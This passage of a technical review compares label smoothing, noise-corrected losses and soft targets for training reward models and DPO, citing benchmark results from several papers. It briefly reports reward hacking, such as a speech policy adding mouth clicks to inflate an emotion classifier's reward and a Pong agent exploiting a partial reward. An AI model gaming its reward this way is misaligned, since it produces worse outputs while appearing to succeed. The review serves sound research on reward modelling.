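Label smoothing hardly changed accuracy on held-out pairs. Accuracy fell on HHH Alignment in all four comparisons, by 1.0 to 2.7 points, and rose or stayed the same on MT-Bench. Yang and colleagues also tested Mistral 7B, a larger model, on RewardBench. Smoothing raised its accuracy from 68.2% to 72.1% with 40,000 pairs and left it at 76.3% with 400,000.

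The RewardBench averages hide large gains and losses in individual categories. When Mistral 7B gained 3.9 points on average, its accuracy on reasoning rose from 57.9% to 79.7%, while its accuracy on safety fell from 74.7% to 67.5%. The older Gemma model improved only on reasoning when trained with 400,000 pairs, but got worse on reasoning with 40,000. These results make it hard to predict how smoothing will affect another reward model, and Yang and colleagues concluded that it brought no consistent improvement. Averaging the scores of three reward models was more reliable but required three times as much training.

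### Smoothing a model that reads both responses

*GRAM* reports more benefit from label smoothing, but its reward model has a different, generative design. A language model reads the prompt and both responses together, then predicts the token A or B for the better one. The margin is the difference between the model's raw outputs for the two tokens, so the derivation above applies unchanged. The chain problem does not arise, because responses have no individual scores and the margins of separate pairs need not add up.

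Wang, Gan and colleagues trained models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters in two stages of one epoch each. In the first, the models learned to write both responses to a prompt, using 400,000 Unified-Feedback pairs without their labels. In the second, they learned to predict the labels, with label smoothing set to ε = 0.1.

When they varied ε, accuracy on RewardBench was highest, at 85.1%, with ε at 0.1, and lower at 0.01 and above 0.1. The paper gives two incompatible accounts of accuracy on held-out pairs from the training collection. In one, accuracy rises until ε reaches 0.1, and in the other it peaks at 71.9% near 0.01. A smaller best ε would make sense for these pairs because their labels come from the same sources as the training labels, so overconfidence about those sources does less harm.

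A further experiment on the 3-billion-parameter model separates the smoothing from the two-stage training:

| Model and loss | Held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| Labels only, no smoothing | 65.3% | 78.8% |
| Labels only, plain smoothing | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| Labels only, GRAM's smoothing | 66.7% | 80.2% |
| Two stages, no smoothing | 68.4% | 82.1% |
| Two stages, plain smoothing | 69.1% | 82.5% |
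| Two stages, GRAM's smoothing | 70.6% | 83.6% |

The paper does not explain how GRAM's smoothing differs from plain smoothing, and the formula it derives is the plain one. The results for plain smoothing are therefore a better guide to the formula's effect, and they show gains of 0.2 to 0.9 points. On the 8-billion-parameter model trained only on labelled data, plain smoothing raised accuracy by 1.1 points on held-out pairs and 0.7 on RewardBench but lowered it by 0.8 on HHH Alignment. The unlabelled first stage had a larger effect, since removing it lowered RewardBench accuracy by 3.9 points.

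The effect on policies was larger than these figures suggest. Wang, Gan and colleagues used the reward models to train a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of a baseline system. The policy won 4.6% of comparisons before PPO, 6.8% after training with the unsmoothed generative model, 8.8% with plain smoothing and 12.6% with GRAM. Adjusting for answer length did not change the order.

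Smoothing may have helped the policy so much because of how rewards were computed. A response's reward was the probability that it beat a reference response, so it always lay between 0 and 1. An overconfident model would give most responses a reward close to 0 or 1, so two good responses would get nearly the same reward even if one was better. Smoothing would move rewards away from these extremes and widen the gap between the two. A reward model that scores single responses has no such upper limit on its rewards, so the benefit may not carry over to it.

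Spreading the rewards better did not make the policy truthful. When prompted for the third verse of Rick Astley's "Never Gonna Give You Up", the policy trained with plain smoothing produced made-up lyrics.

Wang, Gan and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing has a poor record in training language models to write text, citing experiments by Ruan and colleagues (2024) in which it made some models worse. A likely reason is that, when a language model predicts the next token, smoothing moves probability to tens of thousands of other tokens, nearly all of which would be nonsense in that position. A preference pair has only two possible labels, so smoothing moves probability to the opposite preference, which some people hold.

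### Smoothing machine-made labels for music

The clearest measurement of reduced overconfidence comes from a reward model for generated music. Ma, Xia and colleagues (2026) built the model in *CMI-RewardBench* to give separate scores for musicality and for how well the music follows its instructions. They first trained it on about 110,000 pairs labelled by Qwen3-Omni, a model that takes audio as input, and then fine-tuned it on about 4,000 pairs labelled by people.

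Without smoothing, the first stage made the model overconfident in its wrong predictions of human preferences. Its loss on human-labelled test pairs could exceed 1.2, even though its accuracy was above 70%. Giving every pair a 50% probability would have produced a loss of 0.693. Loss on held-out machine labels stayed stable, so a developer who checked only those would have missed the problem.

Ma and colleagues then repeated the first stage with smoothing. They set their parameter to 0.2, but their formula returns half of that to the recorded label, so the target was 90% and ε was 0.1 in the notation used here. The smoothed model had a loss of about 0.56 on the human-labelled pairs before it had trained on any human labels. Accuracy after fine-tuning also improved:

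| Training | Musicality | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | 75.0% | 69.3% |
| Machine labels without smoothing, then human labels | 75.2% | 71.0% |
| Machine labels with smoothing, then human labels | 77.8% | 74.0% |

Without smoothing, 110,000 machine labels were worth almost nothing for musicality. With it, they added nearly three points.

Smoothing may not explain all of the gain, because Ma and colleagues also shortened the first stage, and early stopping reduces overconfidence too. The unsmoothed model trained to convergence for about 14,000 steps, which would be roughly six epochs at the batch size they give elsewhere, while the smoothed model trained for 1.5 epochs. The test set also has only 500 pairs, so the improvements over the unsmoothed model amount to 13 more correct answers on musicality and 15 on instructions.

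Another result from Ma and colleagues suggests that smoothing did have an effect of its own. When they varied the length of the first stage from 2,000 to 20,000 steps, the smoothed model's accuracy on the human-labelled test stayed within about a percentage point of 75.3%, while the unsmoothed model was more sensitive to when training stopped. But on Music Arena, a set of preferences from a public website, the smoothed model began to get worse after about 6,000 steps, so they kept the early stopping.

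They also tried smoothing on a mixture of labels from Qwen3-Omni and Gemini. It raised accuracy on their own human-labelled test from 76.8% to 77.5% and on Music Arena from 69.9% to 70.7%. But on PAM, where people had rated individual clips, the correlation between the model's scores and the ratings fell from 0.55 to 0.45, a bigger change than either improvement.

### Smoothing alongside other regularisers

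*RRPO* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of reward hacking in emotional speech. The reward model is a classifier that recognises emotions in recordings. A policy trained on the ordinary classifier learned to add mouth clicks and harsh consonants, which raised its reward but made the speech sound worse.

They fine-tuned the classifier on 10,000 Mandarin recordings with three regularisers. Label smoothing set the target to 92% for the labelled emotion and 2% for each of the other four. The second method mixed segments of different recordings, along with their labels. The third, adversarial training, exposed the classifier to small disturbances designed to mislead it. Twenty listeners then rated the policies' speech out of 5. Naturalness rose from 3.61 with the ordinary classifier to 3.81 with the regularised one, and emotional expressiveness rose from 3.65 to 3.78.

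The listening tests cover only the combination, so they cannot show how much smoothing contributed to reducing the hacking. A separate test of the classifier adds the methods one at a time:

| Classifier | IEMOCAP (English) | MER2023 (Mandarin) | ESD (Mandarin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 66.0% | 50.9% | 64.4% |
| With smoothing | 66.8% | 51.4% | 72.8% |
| With smoothing and mixing | 69.1% | 52.7% | 82.3% |
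| With all three | 68.0% | 54.8% | 81.7% |

Smoothing helped on all three datasets, but mixing recordings added more on each. The paper does not make clear whether the baseline had the same fine-tuning on the 10,000 recordings. If it did not, some of the gain in the second row comes from extra data.

Another reason not to carry the result over to pairwise reward models is that Wang, Gao and colleagues define the policy's reward as the negative of the regularised training loss. The smoothed part of that loss is lowest when the classifier gives the intended emotion a probability of 92%, so a policy that raises the probability to 99% gets a lower reward from that part. Smoothing therefore limits the reward the policy can gain. A policy trained on a pairwise reward model receives the score itself, so a higher score always means a higher reward.

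### Smoothing only the unanimous labels

If smoothing biases well-measured preferences, one option is not to smooth them. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach with a reward model that predicts how a group of people would rate a single response. Raters place the response in one of six categories, from helpful and harmless (worth 1) to unhelpful and harmful (worth −3), and the training target is the share of raters who chose each category.

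Li and colleagues smooth a target only when every rater chose the same category. They move 0.001 of the probability to the next most likely category. In their example, this is the adjacent category, "neutral helpful" and harmless, which is worth 0.5. They leave a target unchanged when raters disagree, because it already contains uncertainty.

They prove that this distorts the targets less than uniform smoothing does. They measure distortion by the optimal transport distance. Each amount of probability moved between two categories is multiplied by the difference in their values, and the distance is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other. Moving 0.001 from the best category to the next one gives a distance of 0.0005. Spreading the same 0.001 evenly over the other five gives 0.0022, because uniform smoothing moves some of it to the category worth −3, as if a few people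 had found the response harmful when everyone found it helpful.

With pairs, only one other outcome can receive the probability, so that part of the argument doesn't apply. The argument for leaving split labels unsmoothed still holds, but only when each pair has labels from several people. A 75-25 split can then stay at 75% instead of dropping to 70%. In a dataset with one label per pair, every label is unanimous, so the selective rule is the same as ordinary smoothing.

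However, agreement among a few people is weak evidence that a preference is certain. When 73% of people prefer one response, about one in twenty unanimous verdicts from three annotators favours the other. Moving only 0.001 of the probability to the other response would set the target for a unanimous pair at 99.9%, a reward margin of 6.9. A sensible amount of smoothing depends on how many people judged the pair and how closely they agreed, which is a reason to choose ε separately for each pair.

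## Softening confidence is different from correcting wrong labels

Suppose that 75% of people prefer response A to response B, but 10% of labels are recorded as the opposite of what the annotator meant. In a large sample, 70% of the labels then favour A (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), so a reward model trained with the ordinary loss predicts 70%. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the prediction to 66%, which is further from the true 75%. Recovering the true value requires a noise-corrected loss based on an explicit model of how labels go wrong.

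The table compares two noise-corrected losses with the ordinary loss and with label smoothing, known as the conservative loss in papers on DPO. All but the ordinary loss use the same ε.

| Loss | Formula for a pair with margin d | Prediction for A, given many labels |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −log σ(d) | 70% |
| Conservative (label smoothing) | −(1−ε) log σ(d) − ε log σ(−d) | 66% |
| Mixture likelihood | −log[(1−ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)] | 75% |
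| Unbiased | [−(1−ε) log σ(d) + ε log σ(−d)] / (1−2ε) | 75% |

The two corrected losses agree when a pair has many labels, but behave very differently when it has only one, as in most preference datasets.

### A likelihood that allows for mistakes

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots, using people's choices between video clips one or two seconds long. They assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make some mistakes however obvious the better clip is. A random answer is wrong half the time, so ε is 0.05. Under the Bradley-Terry model alone, the chance of a mistake at a margin of 10 is only 1 in 22,000.

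With this assumption, the predicted probability of a recorded label lies between 5% and 95%. The loss on a pair therefore stays between 0.051 and 3.0, while the ordinary loss is 10 at a margin of −10 and keeps rising as the margin falls.

The gradient shows what this does to a suspicious label. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the recorded label is right, given the model's current scores, is

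(1−ε)σ(d) / [(1−ε)σ(d) + εσ(−d)]

The pull towards the label equals this probability minus σ(d). At a margin of −5, the label has an 11% chance of being right, and the pull is 0.107, compared with 0.993 under the ordinary loss. The pull is strongest, at 0.63, near a margin of −1.5 and fades in both directions from there, so a label that contradicts a large margin has almost no influence.

This protection depends on the network having already learned the right answer from other pairs. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, the scores start equal and no other label involves option 3, so the pull towards the wrong label starts at 0.45 and never reaches zero, and option 3's reward still goes to infinity. The same mechanism can also do harm, because a network that has learned something false will discount correct labels that contradict it.

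Christiano and colleagues used several other regularisers:

- They trained an ensemble of reward models, each on a random resample of the comparisons, then normalised the models' rewards and averaged them.
- For each model, they held out 1/e of the data (about 37%) for validation.
- They penalised the squared size of the weights, tuning the penalty so that the validation loss stayed 10% to 50% above the training loss.
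- In some domains they added dropout, which disables randomly chosen network units during training.
- When a person judged two clips equally good, they set the target to 50%.

The adjustable penalty directly counteracts loss collapse. For example, if the validation loss is stuck at 0.5, the penalty should be stronger when the training loss is below 0.33. Adjusting the penalty doesn't require an estimate of how many labels are wrong.

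Early experiments suggested that these changes helped, but Christiano and colleagues did not test the error model separately. Their ablations removed the weight penalty, the ensemble and several other components, but never the 10% assumption. They also found a failure that none of these regularisers prevented. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long, repetitive volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, so correcting its labels would not have helped.

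### Subtracting the loss for the opposite label

Eric Mitchell proposed the conservative loss for DPO in a 2023 note. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) shows that it is an upper bound on the mixture likelihood. The two losses are equal at a margin of zero, but at a margin of −10 with ε = 0.05, the mixture likelihood is 3.0 and the conservative loss is 9.5. The conservative loss therefore keeps a contradicted label's strong pull on the model, which the mixture likelihood removes.

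Chowdhury and colleagues then derive a loss whose average over random flips equals the loss on the true labels. Write L(w, l) for the Bradley-Terry loss on the recorded label and L(l, w) for the loss on its reverse. Their formula is

[(1−ε)L(w, l) − εL(l, w)] / (1−2ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 1.125 times the loss on the recorded label minus 0.125 times the loss on its reverse. The recorded label is right 90% of the time. The flips therefore cancel out on average, because the loss on the true label has a weight of 0.9 × 1.125 − 0.1 × 0.125 = 1 and the loss on the false label has a weight of 0.1 × 1.125 − 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.

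The formula also simplifies to

−log σ(d) − [ε / (1−2ε)] · d

Label smoothing adds ε times the margin to the ordinary loss, which discourages large margins. The unbiased loss is label smoothing with a negative parameter, so it subtracts a multiple of the margin and encourages large margins. At ε = 0.1, the parameter is −0.125 and the target probability is 112.5%, which no margin can reach.

Chowdhury and colleagues compare the gradients and prove that the unbiased loss pulls towards every recorded label more strongly than the ordinary loss, by ε/(1−2ε), while the conservative loss pulls less strongly, by ε. The table gives the pull at ε = 0.1 for these losses and the mixture likelihood. A negative number means training reduces the margin.

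| Margin d | Ordinary | Mixture likelihood | Conservative | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.000 | 0.0004 | 0.900 | 1.125 |
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.050 | 0.893 | 1.118 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.104 | 0.019 | 0.244 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.006 | −0.093 | 0.132 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −0.100 | 0.125 |

When a label is wrong, the unbiased loss pulls the model towards it more strongly than the other losses do. The loss is right only on average, because it also pulls harder towards correct labels, which outnumber the wrong ones.

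The last row shows the drawback of the unbiased loss. At large margins the ordinary loss has a gradient close to zero, but the unbiased loss still has a gradient of magnitude 0.125, so the margin grows in proportion to the number of training steps. The loss on the pair falls below zero and keeps falling, to −1.25 at a margin of 10 and −12.5 at 100. A developer who uses this loss to prevent overconfidence needs another limit on the margins, such as early stopping or a penalty on the weights.

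Collecting a few more labels per pair may not be enough to keep the best margin finite under either corrected loss, because the share of labels favouring one response must lie strictly between ε and 1−ε. A 9-to-1 split fails this condition at ε = 0.1, and a 2-to-1 split fails it at ε = 0.4. Under the ordinary loss, a single dissenting label is enough to keep the best margin finite.

The correction also makes training noisier. Random flips add a variance of ε(1−ε)d²/(1−2ε)² to the unbiased loss on a pair, which grows with the square of the margin. Chowdhury and colleagues bound this variance by assuming limits on the network's outputs and parameters. They then prove that, for a simple class of policies whose starting version covers the possible responses well, training with labels randomly flipped at rate ε needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many pairs as training with clean labels. That is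 about 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25% and 25 times at 40%.

### Movie reviews with 40% of the labels flipped

Chowdhury and colleagues tested the losses on a task where they knew both the true reward and the flip rate. A GPT-2 Large model generated four continuations from the first 20 tokens of each IMDb movie review, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, which was higher for positive reviews. They formed all six pairs from each set of four and kept only pairs whose true rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels at random and trained on 10,000 pairs for 1,000 steps, with 16 pairs per step.

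They used each loss in two ways, to train a reward model for PPO and to train a policy directly with DPO. The table gives the mean true reward of the final policies:

| Training loss | Reward model, then PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, clean labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary, 40% flipped | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Conservative, 40% flipped | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Unbiased, 40% flipped | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The standard deviations in the paper are about as large as these means allow, so nearly every review must have scored close to 0 or 1. About 22% of the reviews were therefore negative after PPO with the ordinary reward model, 13% with the conservative one and 6% with the unbiased one.

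Smoothing helped the reward model but seemed to hurt DPO. The DPO result is uncertain because ordinary DPO scored 0.93 after 200 steps, 0.72 after 400 and 0.88 from step 600 onwards. If training had stopped at step 400, smoothing would have scored higher, at 0.82 to 0.72. The standard deviations measure variation between reviews, not between training runs, so they can't be used to tell whether a gap of 0.05 would recur in another run.

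If smoothing does hurt DPO here, small margins are a likely reason. When 40% of labels are flipped, even a unanimous preference shows up as 60% in the data, which gives a margin of 0.41 under the ordinary loss. Smoothing with ε = 0.4 lowers the prediction to 52% and the margin to 0.08. In DPO, the margin also measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so a margin one-fifth the size means much less movement towards positive reviews. The true reward under conservative DPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84 from step 200 onwards, which fits a policy that soon stopped moving. A separate reward model mainly has to rank the reviews correctly. PPO can then keep raising the score even if the margins are small, within the limits of the KL penalty.

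The unbiased loss probably did well because it weighted all labels almost equally. At ε = 0.4, its gradient with respect to the margin stays between 2 and 3 in size. Training therefore resembles the first gradient step under the ordinary loss, when every label has equal weight. With 10,000 pairs, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about 2,000, and random variation would typically change that difference by only about 100. Sentiment is also a simple property shared by thousands of pairs, so the network could learn it from the correctly labelled majority.

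That makes this a favourable test for the unbiased loss. The flips were random and equally likely on every pair, the flip rate was known, and one response in each pair was clearly better. Training was also short, with each pair appearing about 1.6 times on average, so the margins had little time to grow too large. A result after 1,000 steps is therefore not evidence that the unbiased loss would be safe after 100,000. Im and Li argue in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* that theory should address such limited training instead of assuming convergence.

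The flip rate itself was high but not absurd. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put noise in preference data at 20% to 40%.

Chowdhury and colleagues also ran DPO on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset without adding any flips. The true flip rate is unknown, so they tried four values of ε with the unbiased loss and chose 0.1, which worked best. With Llama 2 7B, the unbiased loss improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, ordinary DPO by 45.8% and the conservative loss by 39.2%. The order was the same with GPT-2 Large. However, they used the same ε for the conservative loss, and a smaller value might have suited it better.

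### A loss printed with the wrong sign

Later papers usually call the unbiased loss "robust DPO" or "rDPO", but readers should check which formula they mean. Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, attribute this loss to Chowdhury and colleagues:

(1−ε)L(w, l) + εL(l, w)

The plus sign makes the formula the conservative loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues were trying to improve on. Sun and colleagues also describe ε as a smoothing factor, so the error extends beyond one equation. Their experiments include an rDPO baseline, which beat DPO by 1.0 points with Llama 3 and 1.2 points with Mistral on AlpacaEval 2, a test of instruction following. If their code matches their formula, label smoothing produced those gains.

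A simple way to tell the two losses apart is to check for negative values during training. The unbiased loss on a pair falls below zero once the margin is large enough, but the conservative loss never does.

The name causes confusion too. A different method, R-DPO, penalises long responses and has nothing to do with label noise.

### Whether smoothing counters label noise

The debate over smoothing and noisy labels began in image classification. In *Does label smoothing mitigate label noise?*, Lukasik, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2020) found that smoothing could compete with loss-correction methods, even though it is equivalent to adding random flips to the labels and so ought to make noise worse. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* (2022) summarises their explanation as a combination of label correction and smaller weights. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) remarks that theory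 offers little explanation for smoothing's advantages over loss correction beyond its being "conservative".

*To Smooth or Not?* (2021) finds that the opposite adjustment, negative smoothing, becomes the better choice as label noise rises. *A Gift from Label Smoothing* says that positive smoothing over-smooths at high noise, leaving predictions too close to even. The 66% prediction at the start of this section is a mild case of this, and the 52% prediction on the movie reviews is a severe one.

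The two findings are compatible. If flips are equally likely on every pair and affect fewer than half the labels, the majority label stays the same, so with unlimited data the ordinary, conservative and unbiased losses would all rank the two responses correctly. They differ in the size of the margin, which smoothing makes too small and the unbiased loss gets right. With limited data, the unbiased loss amplifies random variation in the labels, while smoothing limits how confidently the network can fit any one label. Smoothing therefore makes more sense when labels are scarce and only the order matters, and correction when many similar pairs reflect the same preference and the policy depends on the size of the margins.

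Correction also requires a reason to believe that some minority labels are mistakes. If people really are split 75 to 25 and no labels were flipped, a model trained with a corrected loss (ε = 0.1) will predict 81%, because the loss treats part of the minority's opinion as error. It is impossible to tell from the labels alone whether those labels are errors or real preferences.

Real flip rates also probably vary between pairs, since annotators make more mistakes on close or difficult comparisons than on obvious ones. A single ε corrects too little on the hard pairs and too much on the easy ones. For an easy pair with a 99% preference and no flips, any ε above 1% puts the preference above 1−ε and sends the margin to infinity.

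### Inferring which labels are wrong

Some newer methods drop the assumption of a single flip rate and judge each label separately. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, compare each label with the model's predictions for similar examples. Their method, SelectiveRM, works in four steps:

1. A fixed network turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
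2. For every labelled example and every prediction in a batch, the method computes a cost, which is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss of the prediction against the label.
3. It finds the cheapest way to match labels with predictions, but only has to match a chosen fraction of them. The labels left out are the ones that no similar example supports.
4. It trains the reward model only on the matches.

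The best fraction to keep is roughly one minus the noise rate, so a developer still has to estimate how many labels are wrong, but not how the errors are distributed.

Pan and colleagues tested SelectiveRM on reward models that score single responses as good or bad, not on pairs. They flipped training labels in three datasets and measured the error on clean test labels. Two of the baselines are close relatives of the losses above, since forward correction applies the mixture likelihood's idea to single labels and negative smoothing does the same for the unbiased loss. The table gives the mean squared error, where lower is better:

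| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Forward correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| Negative smoothing | 0.073 | 0.111 | 0.074 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

Negative smoothing beat forward correction on all three datasets by this measure, but did worse on all three by mean absolute error, which penalises large errors less heavily. Most of SelectiveRM's advantage came from leaving labels out. A version that left labels out without comparing the texts had errors of 0.065, 0.109 and 0.062.

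Pan and colleagues also tested the effect on policies. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on the PKU-SafeRLHF reward models with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had another language model judge the safety of its answers. Compared with the uncorrected reward model, SelectiveRM raised the safety score from 0.727 to 0.745 on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, and from 0.217 to 0.268 on FFT, which covers factuality, fairness and toxicity.

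The method relies on correct labels agreeing with their neighbours. If annotators consistently prefer longer answers, the biased labels will agree with each other and SelectiveRM will keep them. The experiments also compared texts using vectors from an existing reward model, which had already been trained on preferences.

Pan and colleagues' attempt to measure noise in unmodified datasets shows how hard it is to set the noise rate. An automatic tool flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF as suspect, while Wang and colleagues' models contradicted 25%. But the tool appears to have assessed responses one at a time, since it counted about twice as many examples as the dataset has pairs. A rejected response can be good and still be the worse of the two, so many of the flagged labels may be correct.

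*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) uses the policy's own margins to estimate whether each pair is labelled correctly. It compares the pair's margin with a running average and uses the difference to divide the pair's weight among three possibilities. A margin far above average suggests a correct label, one far below suggests a flipped label, and one near average suggests a tie. The corresponding losses are the ordinary DPO loss, the DPO loss with the label reversed, and a loss that is smallest at a margin of zero, and training minimises their weighted sum. PLC-DPO can therefore reverse the pull of a suspicious label, whereas the mixture likelihood can only reduce it.

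This is risky early in training, when the margins mean little. If the policy starts with a wrong preference, the method may reverse correct labels and reinforce the mistake. Cho and colleagues therefore begin with ordinary DPO for the first 7% of training, then phase in the correction and apply it most strongly where one of the three possibilities clearly dominates. Without these precautions, the policy won only 48.9% of comparisons against one trained with ordinary DPO, versus 59.0% for the full method.

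Cho and colleagues also flipped up to 30% of the labels and compared each policy with one trained by ordinary DPO on clean labels. At a flip rate of 30%, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons, *ROPO*'s method, which filters out suspicious pairs, won 56.9%, and a baseline called rDPO won 26.9%. The test used only 80 prompts, so the gap between PLC-DPO and *ROPO*'s method could be due to chance. The rDPO result may not be evidence against the unbiased loss, because the paper cites the length-penalty method as the source of that baseline, and it is unclear which loss the experiment tested.

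PLC-DPO seems to be worse at finding wrong labels when they are on hard pairs. Cho and colleagues measured how often a flipped pair received a higher flip weight than an unflipped one, where guessing would give 50%. In a test with 20% of labels flipped, the figure was 73%. When they concentrated the flips on hard pairs, it was 49% at the same flip rate and only 29% at a flip rate of 5%, so in that last case flipped pairs usually received the lower weight. Some of the unflipped labels were probably already wrong, since an independent reward model disagreed with 23% of the original dataset's labels. Even so, the results on hard pairs matter because human annotators are most likely to make mistakes there.

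## Soft targets that differ from pair to pair

Label smoothing and the noise-corrected losses usually apply one ε to a whole dataset, although some labels are far more reliable than others. Suppose that half the pairs in a dataset have a true preference of 99% and the other half 60%. About 20% of the labels go against the majority, which suggests setting ε = 0.2. Given many labels per pair, a model trained with this smoothing predicts 79% on the clear pairs and 56% on the close ones. The predictions for the close pairs barely change, but the margin on the clear pairs shrinks from 4.6 to 1.35.

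A soft target avoids this by giving each pair its own probability, q. The loss is

−q log σ(d) − (1−q) log σ(−d)

This is the smoothed loss with q in place of 1−ε, so it is lowest at a margin of log(q/(1−q)), which is finite for any target strictly between 0 and 1. Cohere's reward model for Command A is a commercial example. The hard part is finding q when most pairs have only one label. Developers can get it from people, from a group of reward models, or from the model they are training.

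### Votes and rating scales

When several people have judged a pair, the target can be the share of votes after adding one imaginary vote to each side. Without this standard statistical correction, a unanimous vote gives a target of 100% and an infinite best margin. With it, the target is 67% after a single vote, 80% after three unanimous votes and 92% after ten, while a split of 731 to 269 stays at 73%. In the three-option example of Zhu and colleagues, the correction would cut option 3's lead over option 1 from infinity to 0.69, although the wrong label would still put option 3 ahead.

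A cheaper source of soft targets is the graded scale that developers commonly reduce to a binary label. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan et al., 2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four grades of preference, merged "significantly better" with "better", and discarded the pairs with the two lower grades.

Liu and colleagues turn each grade into a target instead. A tie becomes 50%, "slightly better" might become 75%, and "better" becomes 100%. They assume only that the targets for a pair, averaged over annotators, equal the share of people who prefer the response. Individual annotators can be far off as long as their errors cancel. To make this more likely, they propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response.

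Under that assumption, a finer scale gives the same average gradient with less noise. The gradient with respect to the margin is σ(d) − q, so its average depends only on the average target. Suppose 80% of people prefer response A. The table gives one set of labels on each scale that averages 80%:

| Scale | Targets for A | Variance of the target |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 100% in 80% of cases, 0% in 20% | 0.16 |
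| With ties | 100% in 60% of cases, 50% in 40% | 0.06 |
| With ties and "slightly better" | 100% in 20% of cases, 75% in 80% | 0.01 |

Liu and colleagues prove more generally that finer feedback never increases the Rademacher complexity of the learning problem, a measure of how well a class of models can fit random noise. Finer feedback still leaves an incentive for infinite margins, because labels in the top grade have a target of 100%. When ties are the only addition, 60% of the labels in the example have that target.

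They tested the idea with simulated annotators. A 27-billion-parameter reward model supplied a preference probability for each pair in a public dataset of about 80,000, and they drew labels from those probabilities on different scales. They then trained two small reward models five times on each kind of label. Accuracy on held-out pairs stayed between 93% and 94% throughout, but accuracy on RewardBench, which tests other kinds of data, rose clearly:

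| Labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Better or worse | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probabilities | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding ties. However, the simulation was built to satisfy the key assumption, which real annotators may violate. The participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* confirmed only 59% of their "slightly better" verdicts, which suggests a target closer to 60% than 75%.

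### What ties do to the loss

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of ties while keeping the training set at 32,768 pairs, so each tie replaced an ordinary label. The results for Gemma 2 2B include one of the clearest cases of a reward model that ranks well and is wildly overconfident:

| Share of ties | Loss on held-out pairs | Accuracy on held-out pairs | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.48 | 93.6% | 83.2% |
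| 25% | 0.60 | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| 50% | 0.58 | 95.3% | 82.8% |
| 75% | 0.61 | 95.2% | 82.4% |
| 100% | 0.69 | 48.1% | 49.3% |

Without ties, the model ranked almost 94% of the pairs correctly, but its loss was more than nine times 0.693, the loss of a model that scores every response equally. Replacing a quarter of the labels with ties brought the loss down to 0.60 and slightly improved the ranking. The Llama model followed the same pattern, with its loss falling from 1.04 to 0.33.

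Ties work because the loss on a tied pair penalises a large margin in either direction. The network computes all its scores from shared features, so keeping the scores of tied responses close also limits how far it can push apart the scores of similar responses in other pairs. Ties contain no information about which response is better, so a model trained only on them ranks responses no better than chance. Across the two models, mixing in ties changed RewardBench accuracy by between −1.2 and +1.7 points.

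Some researchers treat a tie as a third outcome whose probability depends on a threshold that developers have to tune. Liu and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because policy training requires a score, but not a prediction of whether two responses will tie.

### Measuring preference strength with ten reward models

Most existing datasets have neither repeated votes nor usable grades. Wang and colleagues estimate each pair's preference strength from the labels alone, by averaging the margin across their ten reward models. This average closely tracks GPT-4's agreement with the human labels.

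Three pairs from HH-RLHF show how widely the strength varies. When a user asked how to study efficiently, the annotator chose "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the strength is −5.86. When a user asked for a running routine, the assistant asked in both responses what kind of running the user had in mind, and the strength is 0.003. When a user asked for a singer's home address, the annotator chose a refusal over an answer that gave one, and the strength is 9.16.

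They then sorted the training set by strength, cut it into tenths and trained a reward model on each. The bottom two tenths produced models that did worse than chance on the validation set. The next two produced models with close to 50% accuracy. The other six all worked, but the strongest tenth did not produce the best model, because its training loss collapsed.

*Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use this measure of preference strength, μ. Flipping reverses the labels of the pairs with the lowest μ. Soft labels replace the target of 100% with a lower one. An adaptive margin requires the model to score the two responses further apart when μ is larger.

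The paper's formula for the adaptive margin has μ outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant and have no effect on training. The description fits this loss instead:

−log σ(d − μ)

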